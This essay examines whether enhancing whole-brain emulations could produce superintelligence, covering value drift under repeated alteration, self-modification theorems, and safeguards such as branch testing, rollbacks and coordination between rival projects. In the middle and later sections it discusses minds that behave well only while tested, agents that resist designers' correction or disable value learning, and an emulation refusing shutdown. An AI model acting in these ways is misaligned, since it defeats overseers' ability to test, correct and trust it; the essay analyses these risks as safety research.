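Altering an emulated brain could bring large gains. Sotala argues that a module built for one kind of problem can exploit regularities that a general method has to ignore. A mind able to design such modules might eventually outperform humans in every field, even on hardware no better than a brain. An improved module for designing modules would have the greatest effect, because it would help design all the later ones.

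Emulations might acquire the necessary knowledge faster than today's neuroscientists, since they could record every neuron in a working mind and repeat an experiment exactly. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so emulations would stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries and have to retire. If the research took longer than that, younger copies would have to learn their predecessors' work and continue it.

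Sotala mentions formal proof as an alternative to testing altered copies. Proofs suit programs written to be understood, and Yudkowsky thinks a cleanly designed AI could make a billion successive upgrades with guarantees of correctness. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. Programmers can avoid this problem by choosing programs they understand, but nobody chose the brain's design to make it understandable. Engineers might be able to prove that a new module multiplies correctly, but not that the mind using it would be better off.

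### Access without understanding

Anyone running an old console game in an emulator can change any byte of its memory, but without knowing what the bytes represent, they will mostly crash the game or achieve nothing. Unlike the game, an emulated brain would tolerate many small errors, but nobody knows how far that tolerance extends to deliberate changes.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that the brain's robustness does not extend far. The parts of the brain evolved together, so each depends on the others working in roughly the usual way. Natural selection tested the brain only within the range of conditions that ancestral brains met, and robustness inside that range need not carry over outside it. His main example is psychosis, which can follow from drugs, a tumour or simply lack of sleep.

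He thought successive changes would make the problem worse. The first might work because the brain can absorb it, but the second would act on a brain already outside its usual range, and by the sixth the brain might have no tolerance left. The changes could also interfere with each other. Six changes form 15 pairs, and twenty form 190.

Saved copies reduce the risk by letting operators reverse the harmful changes they detect. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of doing serious harm. The chance that twenty changes are all harmless is then only 36%. If tests catch nine in ten harmful changes and operators reverse them, the chance that the mind is still sound after twenty accepted changes rises to about 90%. After a hundred, it falls to about 59% because the harms that the tests miss accumulate. If Yudkowsky is right that the chance of harm rises with each change, the real figures would be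 worse.

The main objection is that people can recover many abilities after losing a good deal of brain tissue, and some live fairly normal lives with only half a brain. Hanson takes this as a sign of spare capacity. He suggests that the brain is a large collection of mental tools that can combine in many ways, and that for many jobs one could remove 50% to 90% of an emulation's brain modules before performance suffered much. If he is right, the parts depend on each other less than Yudkowsky supposes. Evolution has also favoured some modular organs, which is one reason surgeons can transplant a kidney.

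This is good evidence that the brain can adapt to missing parts, especially when it has months to do so. It is weaker evidence about enhancement, because an injured patient counts as recovered after regaining some of what they lost, whereas an enhanced mind has to exceed its earlier ability and keep its judgement. A brain that can adapt to damage may also adapt to an enhancement until its effect disappears. The first small changes therefore seem more likely to do little than to cause disaster, but large or repeated ones could still overwhelm the brain's ability to adapt.

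### Why evolution has not already made the improvement

Bostrom and Sandberg, who also wrote the emulation roadmap, suggest judging whether a supposed improvement is promising by asking why humans have not already evolved it. If a small genetic change could have produced the improvement, and it would have helped our ancestors, the lack of a good answer suggests a hidden drawback.

In "The Wisdom of Nature", Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg ask why, if a proposed change would be an enhancement, humans have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. Evolution may have been unable to produce the trait. Or the change may serve something people value that did not help their ancestors reproduce, as contraception does. They wrote about biological enhancement, but the same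 question can be asked about changes to an emulation.

Extra neurons do well on this test. They would have required ancestral humans to find more food and made birth more dangerous, but an emulation has neither problem. Stronger concentration also does well. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a hunter-gatherer who focused on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, a risk that an office worker doesn't face.

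Evolution could not make silicon chips, but for a built-in calculator to pass, Bostrom and colleagues also require that evolution could not have achieved the same effect by other means. A brain might have evolved exact arithmetic using neurons. The better explanation for why ours didn't is that hunter-gatherers had little use for it. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor neurological changes might greatly improve people's mathematics.

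Changes to brain chemistry often fail the test. If more acetylcholine (a chemical messenger involved in memory) simply improved memory, the brain could have evolved to produce more of it, so the improvement may impair something else. Similarly, Bostrom and Sandberg warn that sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, so removing an emulation's tiredness might also remove something its mind needs.

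Explaining why evolution did not enlarge the brain further removes only one reason to be suspicious of enlarging it, and doesn't tell an engineer how to connect the new cells. Bostrom and colleagues also describe traits that evolution could not reach because every small step towards them made things worse. Engineers could make all the steps at once, but only if they knew what design to aim for. An evolutionary search that makes small changes and always keeps the current best would get stuck where natural selection did.

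### Uniform scaling and small improvements

In reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson proposed changes that would keep the brain's parts in balance. He thought that speeding up every part equally should obviously work, and that adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere was also a good bet. Experimenters could then search for better relative sizes for the parts. Evolution could not make neurons much faster, or add more without placing heavy demands on the body, so the fact that it did neither is no evidence that these changes would be harmful.

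His argument for speed is strong, provided that the emulation's body and surroundings speed up to match. Enlarging the brain is less simple, because it cannot grow while keeping all its proportions. If the number of neurons doubles and each keeps the same number of connections, each neuron connects to only half as large a share of the others. If each neuron keeps connecting to the same share, it needs twice as many connections, and engineers must weaken them to keep its total input the same. Either arrangement, or a compromise between them, would change how signals spread. Uniform growth is still a safer first experiment than enlarging the frontal cortex alone, because it avoids the problem of one enlarged area dominating the rest.

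Hanson does not expect alterations to change emulations much. In his scenario, people still understand brains too poorly to reorganise emulations and can make only a limited set of useful "tweaks". He supposes that a thousand tweaks become available. After an early burst of discovery, the number grows slowly, and later tweaks may add little value.

A thousand tweaks that each raised output by 1% would still multiply it about 21,000 times if they all combined freely. Hanson's forecast therefore requires most of them to overlap, interfere with each other or suit only particular minds or jobs. Yudkowsky's picture of tightly matched parts gives a reason to expect interference. Because brains are hard to improve, Hanson expects emulations to remain recognisably human for a long time. Yudkowsky fears that some people would keep trying anyway, and that their minds would break down or their goals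 would shift.

### Whether emulation is an extendible method

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines an extendible method as a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a likely example, since its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent.

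Chalmers groups brain emulation with reproduction, as a method that cannot lead beyond human intelligence unless another method supplements it. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same human mind. He also does not count a faster emulation as a more intelligent one. He lists several ways emulation could help find the additional method. Fast or numerous emulations could do the research, brain simulations could teach people how thinking works, and engineers might modify the emulated brains themselves.

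This last route from emulation to superintelligence therefore depends on whether alteration is extendible. Evolutionary search looks like a good candidate, since Chalmers regards artificial evolution as extendible, and an emulation would give it a starting point with human abilities. But he also considers whether human intelligence is a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. He finds this implausible as a general claim about intelligence, but it is more plausible for the brain in particular if Yudkowsky is right about how closely its parts depend on each other. Chalmers suspects that enhancing living brains would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, partly because the brain's architecture may limit thinking. That limit could also apply to an emulation, which avoids the slowness of living cells but keeps the brain's architecture.

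Much also depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If every generation were 10% more capable than the last, multiplying ability a hundredfold would take 49 generations, or about 18 days at 8.8 hours each. Chalmers also describes diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain is followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however long the search continued. Early results would not clearly distinguish the two cases, because both begin with a 10% gain.

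## How values could change during self-modification

A search that raises an emulation's ability does nothing to preserve its values. Experimenters can give copies a mathematics exam and keep the one with the best score, but they have no comparable exam for kindness or fairness. The argument that danger is concentrated at this stage depends on this difference. If nobody can measure values, each round of improvement may change what the mind wants without anyone noticing, and the changes accumulate as the mind gains power.

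### Values without a written record

What a person cares about depends on brain systems for reward, fear, attachment and self-control, on memories, and on habits of attention that make some facts seem important and others not. No part of the brain stores these values separately, so they can't be copied to a file and checked later as a program's settings can. A saved copy of an emulation contains them, but mixed with everything else the brain does. If an alteration changes a million synapses, nobody can tell by comparing the synapses before and after whether the mind's sympathy for others has also changed.

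Experimenters could try to infer the values from behaviour instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and the planner p turns those wants into conduct, mistakes and biases included. The person's conduct π then satisfies

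p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the behavior π, and for any set of wants R, some planner p would produce that behavior. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to a hospital. She may want to help the patients and be good at it, or she may want to harm them and be so bad at it that every attempt helps. Both descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her longer would not show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simpler theory, as scientists often do in such cases, fails here because reversing both the wants and the planner gives a description about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd descriptions, such as that she wants nothing and happens to act this way, are simpler still.

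People nevertheless infer each other's values fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that humans must share assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. These assumptions work for an unaltered emulation, but observers could not be sure they still held after fifty alterations to its brain. Recordings from inside the emulation would add evidence that the theorem leaves out, but someone would still have to work out which activity represents a desire and which a belief. Behaviour during a test can also mislead, since a mind that recognises the test can behave well until it ends.

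### What selection for ability brings with it

Selection changes every trait that tends to accompany a high score. Let r be the correlation between the test score and some trait of character, and let s be the spread of that trait among the variants (its standard deviation). If experimenters keep the best of a thousand copies, the trait shifts in each generation by an average of about

3.2 × r × s.

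A small study could miss a correlation of 0.1. Yet over fifty generations, a correlation that weak would move the trait by 16 times its original spread, if the correlation and the spread stayed the same.

Some undesirable traits could correlate with better performance. A copy that cares little about its friends has more time to work, and a copy that hates losing may work harder for the top score. Desirable traits might also correlate with performance, since patience and honesty about one's own errors help in research. Nobody knows which correlations would dominate in altered brains.

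Adding a test of character to the exam would help only as far as the test measured character. A questionnaire about moral dilemmas favours copies that care about others, but it also favours copies that are good at guessing what the examiners want to hear, which becomes easier as ability rises.

Selection would begin before the first generation, when emulations choose whether to take part. An emulation horrified at creating and deleting damaged copies of itself would refuse. Those that agreed would be unusually tolerant of risk and of harm to copies, and perhaps less careful about preserving their values.

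### Judges that have changed, and faults that appear late

An emulated mind's approval of a change to itself is weak evidence that its values have survived, because the altered brain makes that judgment. A copy with weakened sympathy would not feel that anything was missing. Appeals that once moved it would seem sentimental, and it could sincerely report that its values were fine. Doctors have met patients whose motives changed after an injury or a treatment and who saw nothing wrong.

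Some faults take time to appear. Suppose an alteration in generation five causes paranoia after ten subjective years. If the emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and each generation lasts one subjective year, the first symptoms appear about three and a half days later, in generation fifteen. By then every copy in use descends from the faulty one, and going back to generation four means discarding all the progress since. The delay could be longer if each generation started afresh from the original's memories, because no copy would then live for ten years before the search ended.

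Other faults show only when a person has the opportunity to act on them. Someone may be scrupulous while other people can punish them, but become cruel when nobody can. Experimenters can simulate that kind of power for a copy, but a capable copy might realize it is in a simulation, and they cannot safely give it real power over everyone to see what it does.

### A toy model of drift

A simple example, with figures that are not estimates for any real mind, illustrates how small changes add up. A mind's values are represented as a point in space, and each of fifty alterations moves the point by one unit. If each move is in a random direction, the moves partly cancel, and the point typically ends up √50, or about 7, units from where it started. If every move is in the same direction, it ends up 50 units away.

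Selection would probably combine a small, constant push with larger random changes. A trait with a spread of one unit and a correlation of 0.1 with the test score is pushed 0.32 units per generation. The random changes are larger at first, but their cumulative size grows only with the square root of the number of generations, so the total push exceeds them after about ten generations.

Suppose the experimenters' test detects only shifts of more than 2 units. If they compare each version with its predecessor, the test misses every one-unit shift, even when the last version is 50 units from the first. If they compare each version with the original, they detect constant drift at the third step. They typically detect random drift at about the fifth step, provided that values can vary in many independent ways.

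Saved copies make the second comparison possible, but the model requires measuring the distance between two sets of values, which nobody knows how to do. It also requires the test to work as well on a superhuman mind as on a human one.

The same drift matters more in a more powerful mind. Suppose that with each generation drift grows by one unit and power by 10%, and that potential harm is drift multiplied by power. Potential harm is then 26 after ten generations, about 1,800 after forty and about 5,900 after fifty, so the last ten generations add more than two thirds of the final figure. Experimenters who had coped with the early mistakes might conclude that they could cope with later ones, even though their ability to correct the mind had not grown.

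### Which agents would choose to keep their goals

There is a general reason to expect an intelligent agent to resist value drift. An agent that wants to cure a disease is more likely to succeed if its future self wants to cure it too, so it should avoid changes that would make it stop caring. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) included this preservation of goals among the tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

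Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some agents. In their model, an agent takes an ordinary action at each step and also chooses the utility function that it will use at the next step. A utility function gives each history of events a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise

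s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). The outcome depends on which utility function supplies the future scores, and on whether the agent takes into account that a changed successor will act differently.

| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Does it allow for its successor's changed conduct? | What it does |
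|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | The result is the same either way | Adopts a goal that every outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that leave its conduct equally good by its first goal |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic agent would set every score to 1 and lose interest in chess. A realistic agent would leave the function alone because it would foresee its successor playing badly. Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition,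 so their theorem also covers realistic agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

People show traces of all three patterns. A parent who refuses a pill that would make them happy but indifferent to their children reasons like a realistic agent. The same parent might accept a drug that makes dull work feel deeply meaningful, which is closer to the hedonistic pattern. An emulation that alters a brain it does not understand resembles the ignorant agent, because it cannot foresee how its successor will act.

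Preserving an agent's goals is desirable only if the goals are good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it might even switch off the learning, because it would judge any later values by its present ones and consider them mistaken.

### Trusting a more capable successor

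A mind that builds a more capable successor cannot predict each of the successor's decisions, because if it could, it would already be as capable. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what that reason could be for agents that rely on formal proof. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which each agent approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals.

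Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from certain axioms that the action is safe. Before it approves a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it has to prove that whatever these axioms prove to be safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can already prove S itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, so the agent cannot give this general approval even to an exact copy of itself. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

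Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch their own results for agents that maximise expected utility.

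Humans judge by rough probability rather than formal proof, so an emulation might struggle to be confident enough that a change would preserve its values. To have an even chance of keeping them through fifty alterations, it would need to keep the risk of corruption below about 1.4% per alteration. A careful team might achieve that. Yudkowsky imagines a cleanly designed AI going through a billion upgrades. For an emulation to have the same chance over that many, the risk would have to be below about seven in ten billion per upgrade, and no human judgement about a brain is anywhere near that reliable.

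### Why the theorems fit a brain poorly

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has an explicit utility function and knows how each modification will affect it. Neither is true of an emulated human. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a broader difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. Traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to model that environment in every detail, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its model has to fit inside that world. An emulation deciding whether to enlarge its frontal cortex has to make the decision with that cortex, using a picture of its brain far simpler than the brain itself.

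The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this by letting the agent start with a choice whose expected total is up to ε below the best available. A loss of size L at step t looks smaller from the first step, where it counts as only γ^(t−1)L. The agent might therefore accept a modification that causes its successor, at step t, to lose as much as

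ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the point where there is nothing left to lose. Take γ = 0.9, so that the largest possible total is 10, and let ε be 0.1, which is 1% of that total. The possible loss is about 10% by step 23 and everything by step 45. With γ = 0.99 and the same initial tolerance of 1%, it takes about 460 steps to reach total loss, so an agent that cares more about the distant future is safer for longer.

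Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs. If the agent's utility function is never wrong by more than ε, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), however often it modifies itself. In this model, small errors in copying a person's values would be less dangerous than small errors in deciding what to alter. These results describe the worst case for an agent that can make any change to itself and that nobody corrects, not what would probably happen. But an emulated human would certainly choose imperfectly, so the bound on loss would not apply.

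Conflicting desires make it unclear what an emulation should preserve. A dieter wants cake but wishes not to want it, and preserving both desires would preserve the conflict. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. For an emulation, clarifying its goals would itself change its values. If it listed happiness, health and freedom and then rebuilt itself to pursue the list, it would stop caring about anything it had forgotten to include. As a realistic agent, it would then resist anyone who tried to restore the missing values.

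### Values that change in an ordinary life

People's values change even when no one modifies their brains. A revolutionary at twenty may be a conservative at sixty, and having a child can change someone's priorities within days. Most people are content with the values they end up with, and society continues to function. This suggests value drift may be a normal part of having a mind.

The reply is right that drift does not have to end in disaster, since people who want very different things already live together. However, a person's values ordinarily change in a brain whose basic design stays the same, and that design may limit how far they change. Suppose that shared motives such as hunger, affection and fear of pain move the point in the toy model a tenth of the way back towards the start before each step. Random drift then levels off at about 2.3 units and constant drift at 10. Altering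 the brain could change these motives and so weaken their pull.

Ordinary people also have limited power. When someone's values go badly wrong, neighbours, courts and colleagues who do not share the error can usually contain the damage, but they might be unable to contain an enhanced emulation. If people are content after their values change, that is little reassurance either, because they judge the change by their new values.

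### Whether an improved mind could stop the drift

A more serious objection to the fifty-step model is that each improvement might also help the mind understand itself. If it learned by step ten to alter itself further without changing its values, its values would drift about 3 units in total if the drift were random, or 10 if it were constant, instead of 7 or 50.

The safety of enhancement depends heavily on which ability improves first. A search for modifications that rewards high scores in mathematics and programming might produce great mathematicians long before it produced a mind that understood its own motives. It would be better to reward insight into the brain, though experimenters would need to know enough neuroscience to grade the tests.

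A mind that learned how to stop its values from drifting would also have to decide which values to protect. By default it would protect its current ones, including any errors from the first ten steps. If it had lost some of its sympathy, it might see no reason to restore it unless it still wanted to remain faithful to the person who began the process. That wish would make it consult the original, look for differences and try to repair them. Losing that wish would be more dangerous than most other changes of the same size, because the mind would no longer try to correct the other changes.

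### Moral learning and corruption

Some changes might be improvements. Many people whose ancestors defended slavery regard it as a crime, and few of them wish their ancestors had been able to make the family's values permanent. An enhanced mind might recognise cruelty that humans today overlook. A test that measured only how far its values had moved from the original's would count this as drift too.

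Whether a change counts as value drift depends partly on whether the earlier self would approve of it after learning the relevant facts and considering the arguments. Immediate approval can't be required, because a defender of slavery who later came to oppose it would at first have rejected the later view. Changes that come from this kind of learning respond to reasons, so someone who stops eating meat because animals suffer would have kept eating it if animals felt nothing. By contrast, an alteration that happens to weaken the circuits behind sympathy makes a mind callous whatever the facts are.

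Comparing an enhanced mind with an unaltered copy could help to show whether its values changed through learning or corruption. Experimenters could give the copy the same books, conversations and time to think that the enhanced mind had. If the copy came to the same moral view, the alteration was probably not the cause. If it did not, the enhanced mind's values might be corrupted, or its reasoning might be too difficult for the copy to follow. The test would therefore be less informative the more capable the enhanced mind was.

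The enhanced mind could try to explain its reasons, but if it were persuasive enough, it might convince the original of a terrible view as well as a true one. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one agent may be manipulating another when it pushes the other agent into situations where that agent serves its own values badly. An observer applying this definition would first need to know the other agent's values, which behavior alone cannot reveal.

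People also learn morality through experience, not only through arguments. Someone who nurses a dying parent may come to value things they could not have persuaded their younger self to value. Deepening an emulation's capacity for sympathy might have a similar effect, and the original could not fully judge the result without undergoing the change.

These cases involve an old dispute about what morality is. A more intelligent mind might be better at discovering moral facts if such facts do not depend on anyone's feelings. But if morality grows out of human feelings, a mind with altered feelings has no special authority, however intelligent it is. Experimenters would have to decide how much change to allow while this dispute was still unsettled. The more cautious policy would be to allow a change only if an unaltered person could check the reason for it, although this would sometimes block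 a real improvement.

### What partly corrupted values could lead to

People who worry about superintelligent AI built from scratch often expect one of two results. If its designers give it the right goals, the future is extremely good. If they fail, the AI has no particular interest in humans and diverts the resources humans need to other uses, and humans die. An emulation starts with human values, so the result could fall between these two.

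If an enhanced emulation still wanted people to be happy but had lost its respect for their choices, it might feed, house and cure everyone while controlling every detail of their lives. If its sympathy narrowed instead, it might look after its own family or nation generously and leave everyone else poor. Both outcomes would be far worse than a good future, but most people would probably still prefer them to extinction.

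How much good would survive depends on how values combine. Suppose that a good future has ten ingredients, such as friendship, freedom and the absence of pain, and that the emulation achieves each at 90% of the ideal. If the ingredients add up, the result is 90% as good as the ideal. If they multiply, because each is worth little without the others, it is only 35% as good. Losing one ingredient completely would remove 10% of the ideal value in the first case and all of it in the second. Which case is right is hard to settle because people would disagree about examples such as a world of comfortable people who are never allowed to make a decision, which some would call flawed and others worthless.

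Partial failure could also be worse than extinction. Human brains are capable of revenge, jealousy and pleasure in domination, so an enhanced emulation that lost its sympathy but kept its anger could want to keep people alive to punish them. A mind with no interest in people would have no reason to do this. The emulation might also act from conviction, like the persecutors who believed that suffering would save their victims' souls. If its victims were emulations too, it could copy them, prevent them from dying and run them at 1,000 times human speed, so that they would experience a thousand years of suffering in one calendar year.

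How this danger compares with extinction depends on how bad one thinks each outcome is. Suppose extinction counts as 0, a good future as 100 and a cruel one as −1,000. A 1% chance of the cruel future then cancels a 10% chance of the good one. On those numbers, an enhancement project could be a worse gamble than an AI built from scratch, even if it were less likely to kill everyone. If the cruel future counted as −100 instead, it would take a 10% chance of it to cancel the same chance of the good one.

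## Proposed safeguards and the pressure of competition

The risk of enhancing an emulation depends on how people do it. Most of the proposed safeguards rely on the same features of software that make an emulation easy to alter. Operators can save it, copy it, restart it and slow it down. But every safeguard takes time, uses computing power or limits freedom, so a team that fears a rival has a reason to skip it.

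### Testing changes on a branch

Engineers can save an emulated mind, start a copy and alter the copy instead of the only running version. If the altered copy does well, it becomes the new version, and the engineers keep the old one in reserve. At one to three petabytes per mind, fifty accepted versions would fill 50 to 150 petabytes, or less if the engineers stored only the differences between them.

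Deleting an enhanced emulation and restoring a saved copy does not undo the effects of what it has already done, such as advising a government or sending files to another computer. Operators therefore have to limit its contact with outsiders until they trust it. But they enhanced it for its ideas, and a corrupted mind can do harm through its ideas alone. Unaltered emulations could check its work before anyone used it. This would be fairly easy for a bridge design but much harder for a political strategy whose effects take decades to appear.

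The operators must also be willing to restore an earlier version of the emulation. When a fault comes to light ten generations after it was introduced, people who have promised results to investors may prefer to believe that the symptoms are harmless. A project could list in advance the findings that would require a rollback, and leave the decision to roll back to someone who gains nothing from the enhanced mind's work.

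Shulman also proposes using saved copies for emulations that nobody is altering. Experience can change a person's loyalties, so each copy would work only for a limited time before a fresh copy from the same saved state replaced it. Inspectors replaced this way could watch an enhancement project for years without coming to share its aims. But each new copy would not remember earlier inspections and would have to rely on notes, which someone could falsify.

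### Comparing each version with unaltered copies

Small changes add up, so experimenters need to compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Rare faults are easier to test for in an emulation than in a person. If a mind would betray a trust in one out of every thousand tempting situations, experimenters need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A person would soon notice so many staged temptations, but an emulation can begin every trial from the same saved state, with no memory of the others. Running the same trials on an unaltered copy would show whether the original already had the fault.

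An unaltered copy that lives through the same years as the enhanced mind also changes, so experimenters need a freshly restored copy as a second control. If the enhanced mind differs from the fresh copy but agrees with the copy that shared its experiences, those experiences probably explain the difference.

Eventually the original will be unable to follow the enhanced mind's reasoning, but intermediate versions may still be able to. Experimenters could restart all fifty versions and ask each one to judge the same plan. If versions 1 to 11 object and versions 12 to 50 approve, either something went wrong at version 12 or it was the first version able to understand the plan. The experimenters would at least know which alteration to examine. Unaltered emulations of other people should also judge the plan, because every version in the series may share the original's blind spots.

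### Longer generations and an early stop

Longer generations give slowly developing faults time to appear and each improved mind time to suggest changes to the search. But a mind whose values have already shifted can also suggest changes, and these will tend to favour successors like itself. An improved mind's advice is safest when unaltered people can understand the reasons for it.

A more cautious plan is to stop enhancing the minds after a modest gain and have them work on an AI built from scratch, with goals that people can inspect. The minds would have drifted little by then, and they would have less power to do harm than if enhancement had continued. An AI's design is also easier to examine than an altered brain.

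But nobody knows how much enhancement the work would require. If ten generations were not enough, people would use each setback to argue for one more. The designers could also build their own mistaken values into the AI, and their discoveries might help less careful people build a dangerous one.

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes using an emulation without enhancing it. "AI Nanny" is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's name for a limited AI that would watch the world and stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. Turchin thinks a human emulation would suit the job because it would understand instructions in context and have great difficulty improving itself. It would consist of about 10^15 bytes of tangled code, and its working memory would be no larger than a person's. He estimates that running it 1,000 times faster would raise its performance only by a factor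 of about log(1000), or roughly seven if he means the natural logarithm.

Turchin lists many ways the plan could fail. The emulation might abuse its power, become mentally ill, feel like a slave or refuse to let anyone switch it off. He expects testing to reveal most of these problems and wants simpler AI programs to help control its behaviour. However, a mind only seven times as productive as a person could not watch every computer in the world without many copies and a vast surveillance system, and whoever controlled these would hold more power than any government has ever had. The emulation's tangled code would protect only against deliberate redesign, since an evolutionary search can improve a brain that nobody understands. Turchin relies on the guard itself to prevent such searches.

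### Choosing whom to emulate

Turchin would choose someone with extensive training in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety. This person might prepare for years and would be comfortable having many copies that operators often restart. But the project could choose only from people who agreed, and the first scans would destroy the brain. A healthy volunteer would give up the rest of an ordinary life for a procedure that had never worked on a human.

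This could make the first volunteers unusually tolerant of risk. If 5% of people are reckless and one in ten of them would volunteer, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else, about a third of the volunteers would be reckless. Their attitude to risk would matter because the first emulations would probably help decide how quickly enhancement should proceed. Someone who had risked their life on an untested scan might also be too willing to accept untested changes to their mind.

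Some evidence suggests that the technology also appeals to people with worse traits. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts approval of mind uploading, and concluded that people with antisocial personalities could adopt it disproportionately. Other motives may have little to do with character. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues cite research in which fear of death predicted approval, while religious belief may have the opposite effect. These findings concern opinions about a hypothetical technology, and approving of it is very different from volunteering for a fatal scan.

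A project that needs only a few people can reject most applicants. It could look for volunteers among the terminally ill, who would lose much less if the scan failed and so wouldn't have to be reckless to agree. People who had their brains preserved after death would lose even less, but nobody could interview them before the scan, and they would have consented without knowing the project's plan.

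Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations. Testing could be much more thorough than it is with employees, because experimenters could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. The results would at first apply to every copy started from the same saved state. But good conduct in a test or an ordinary life does not prove that someone will behave well with enormous power.

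A project might try to avoid depending on one person's character by combining many brains. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that bases an emulation on scans of thousands of people and sets many of its parameters to their averages. In their story, the emulation is barely coherent at first and needs millions of subjective years of adjustment. Such a mind would have no earlier life from which anyone could judge its character.

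### Why slowness needs coordination

At 1,000 times human speed, a project that gives each generation ten subjective years completes five generations in about 18 days, while a rival that allows one year completes fifty. If each generation increases ability by 10%, the careful project has raised its emulation's ability by a factor of 1.6 and the rival by a factor of 117. A project with a long lead has time to go slowly, but one with an equally advanced rival may feel pressure to shorten each generation.

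The illustrative figures below show how this can lead both sides to rush. Two equal projects each choose to be careful, with a 10% chance of disaster, or fast, with a 40% chance. A fast project always finishes ahead of a careful one, and two projects at the same pace are equally likely to finish first. Each project values its own safe success at 100, its rival's safe success at 20 and a disaster at 0. The table gives the average result for one project.

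| This project's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54 | 12 |
| Fast | 60 | 36 |

Each project does better by going fast, whatever the other does. If both go fast, each gets 36, although each could have had 54.

The result changes if each project values its rival's success at 40 instead of 20. Two careful projects then get 63 each, and one that breaks away gets only 60, so neither has a reason to hurry as long as it believes the other is going slowly. Agreement is therefore easier between projects with similar values, provided that they can check on each other. Quarterly inspections would be useless if a whole search took 18 days, so some of the inspectors would have to be emulations running at a similar speed.

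The more projects there are, the less likely it is that all of them will be careful. If ten projects each have a 90% chance of being careful, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten are careful is about 35%.

### Values that competition could remove

Competition could damage human values even if no project ever had an accident. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might happen. In one, emulated minds replace their own abilities with better, specialised modules, renting one for arithmetic, then one for language, then one for making decisions. Each replacement makes business sense, but eventually no person may be left, and the economy may remain productive with perhaps nobody conscious in it. In the other, the workers remain conscious but lose everything that does not pay, such as play, humour, friendship and art.

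People have these traits partly because the traits helped their ancestors survive and attract mates. They might not be as useful to a worker whose employer could copy it in minutes. People in rich countries can afford leisure today because output has grown faster than the population. Copying could reverse this by letting the number of workers grow as fast as the supply of hardware.

This differs from value drift during a careless search, because the emulations might foresee each change and accept it. An emulation that gave up music to keep its job would do so by choice, but only because it would otherwise lose the income that kept it running.

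Bostrom notes that people can lose a competition and still survive. Those who own enough could keep their old way of life while their share of the world's wealth shrank, as long as everyone else respected their property. To protect more than that, he suggests changing what competition rewards, for instance by taxing some kinds of mind and subsidising others. One country could not do this alone for long if its neighbours grew faster without such rules. He concludes that controlling the process would require a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its authority. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

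### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Shulman expects that if competition among emulations were unregulated, most of the population would belong to superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion for the sake of the whole. His argument depends on the benefits of free copying and deletion, on some people's willingness to accept deletion, and on intense competition for hardware.

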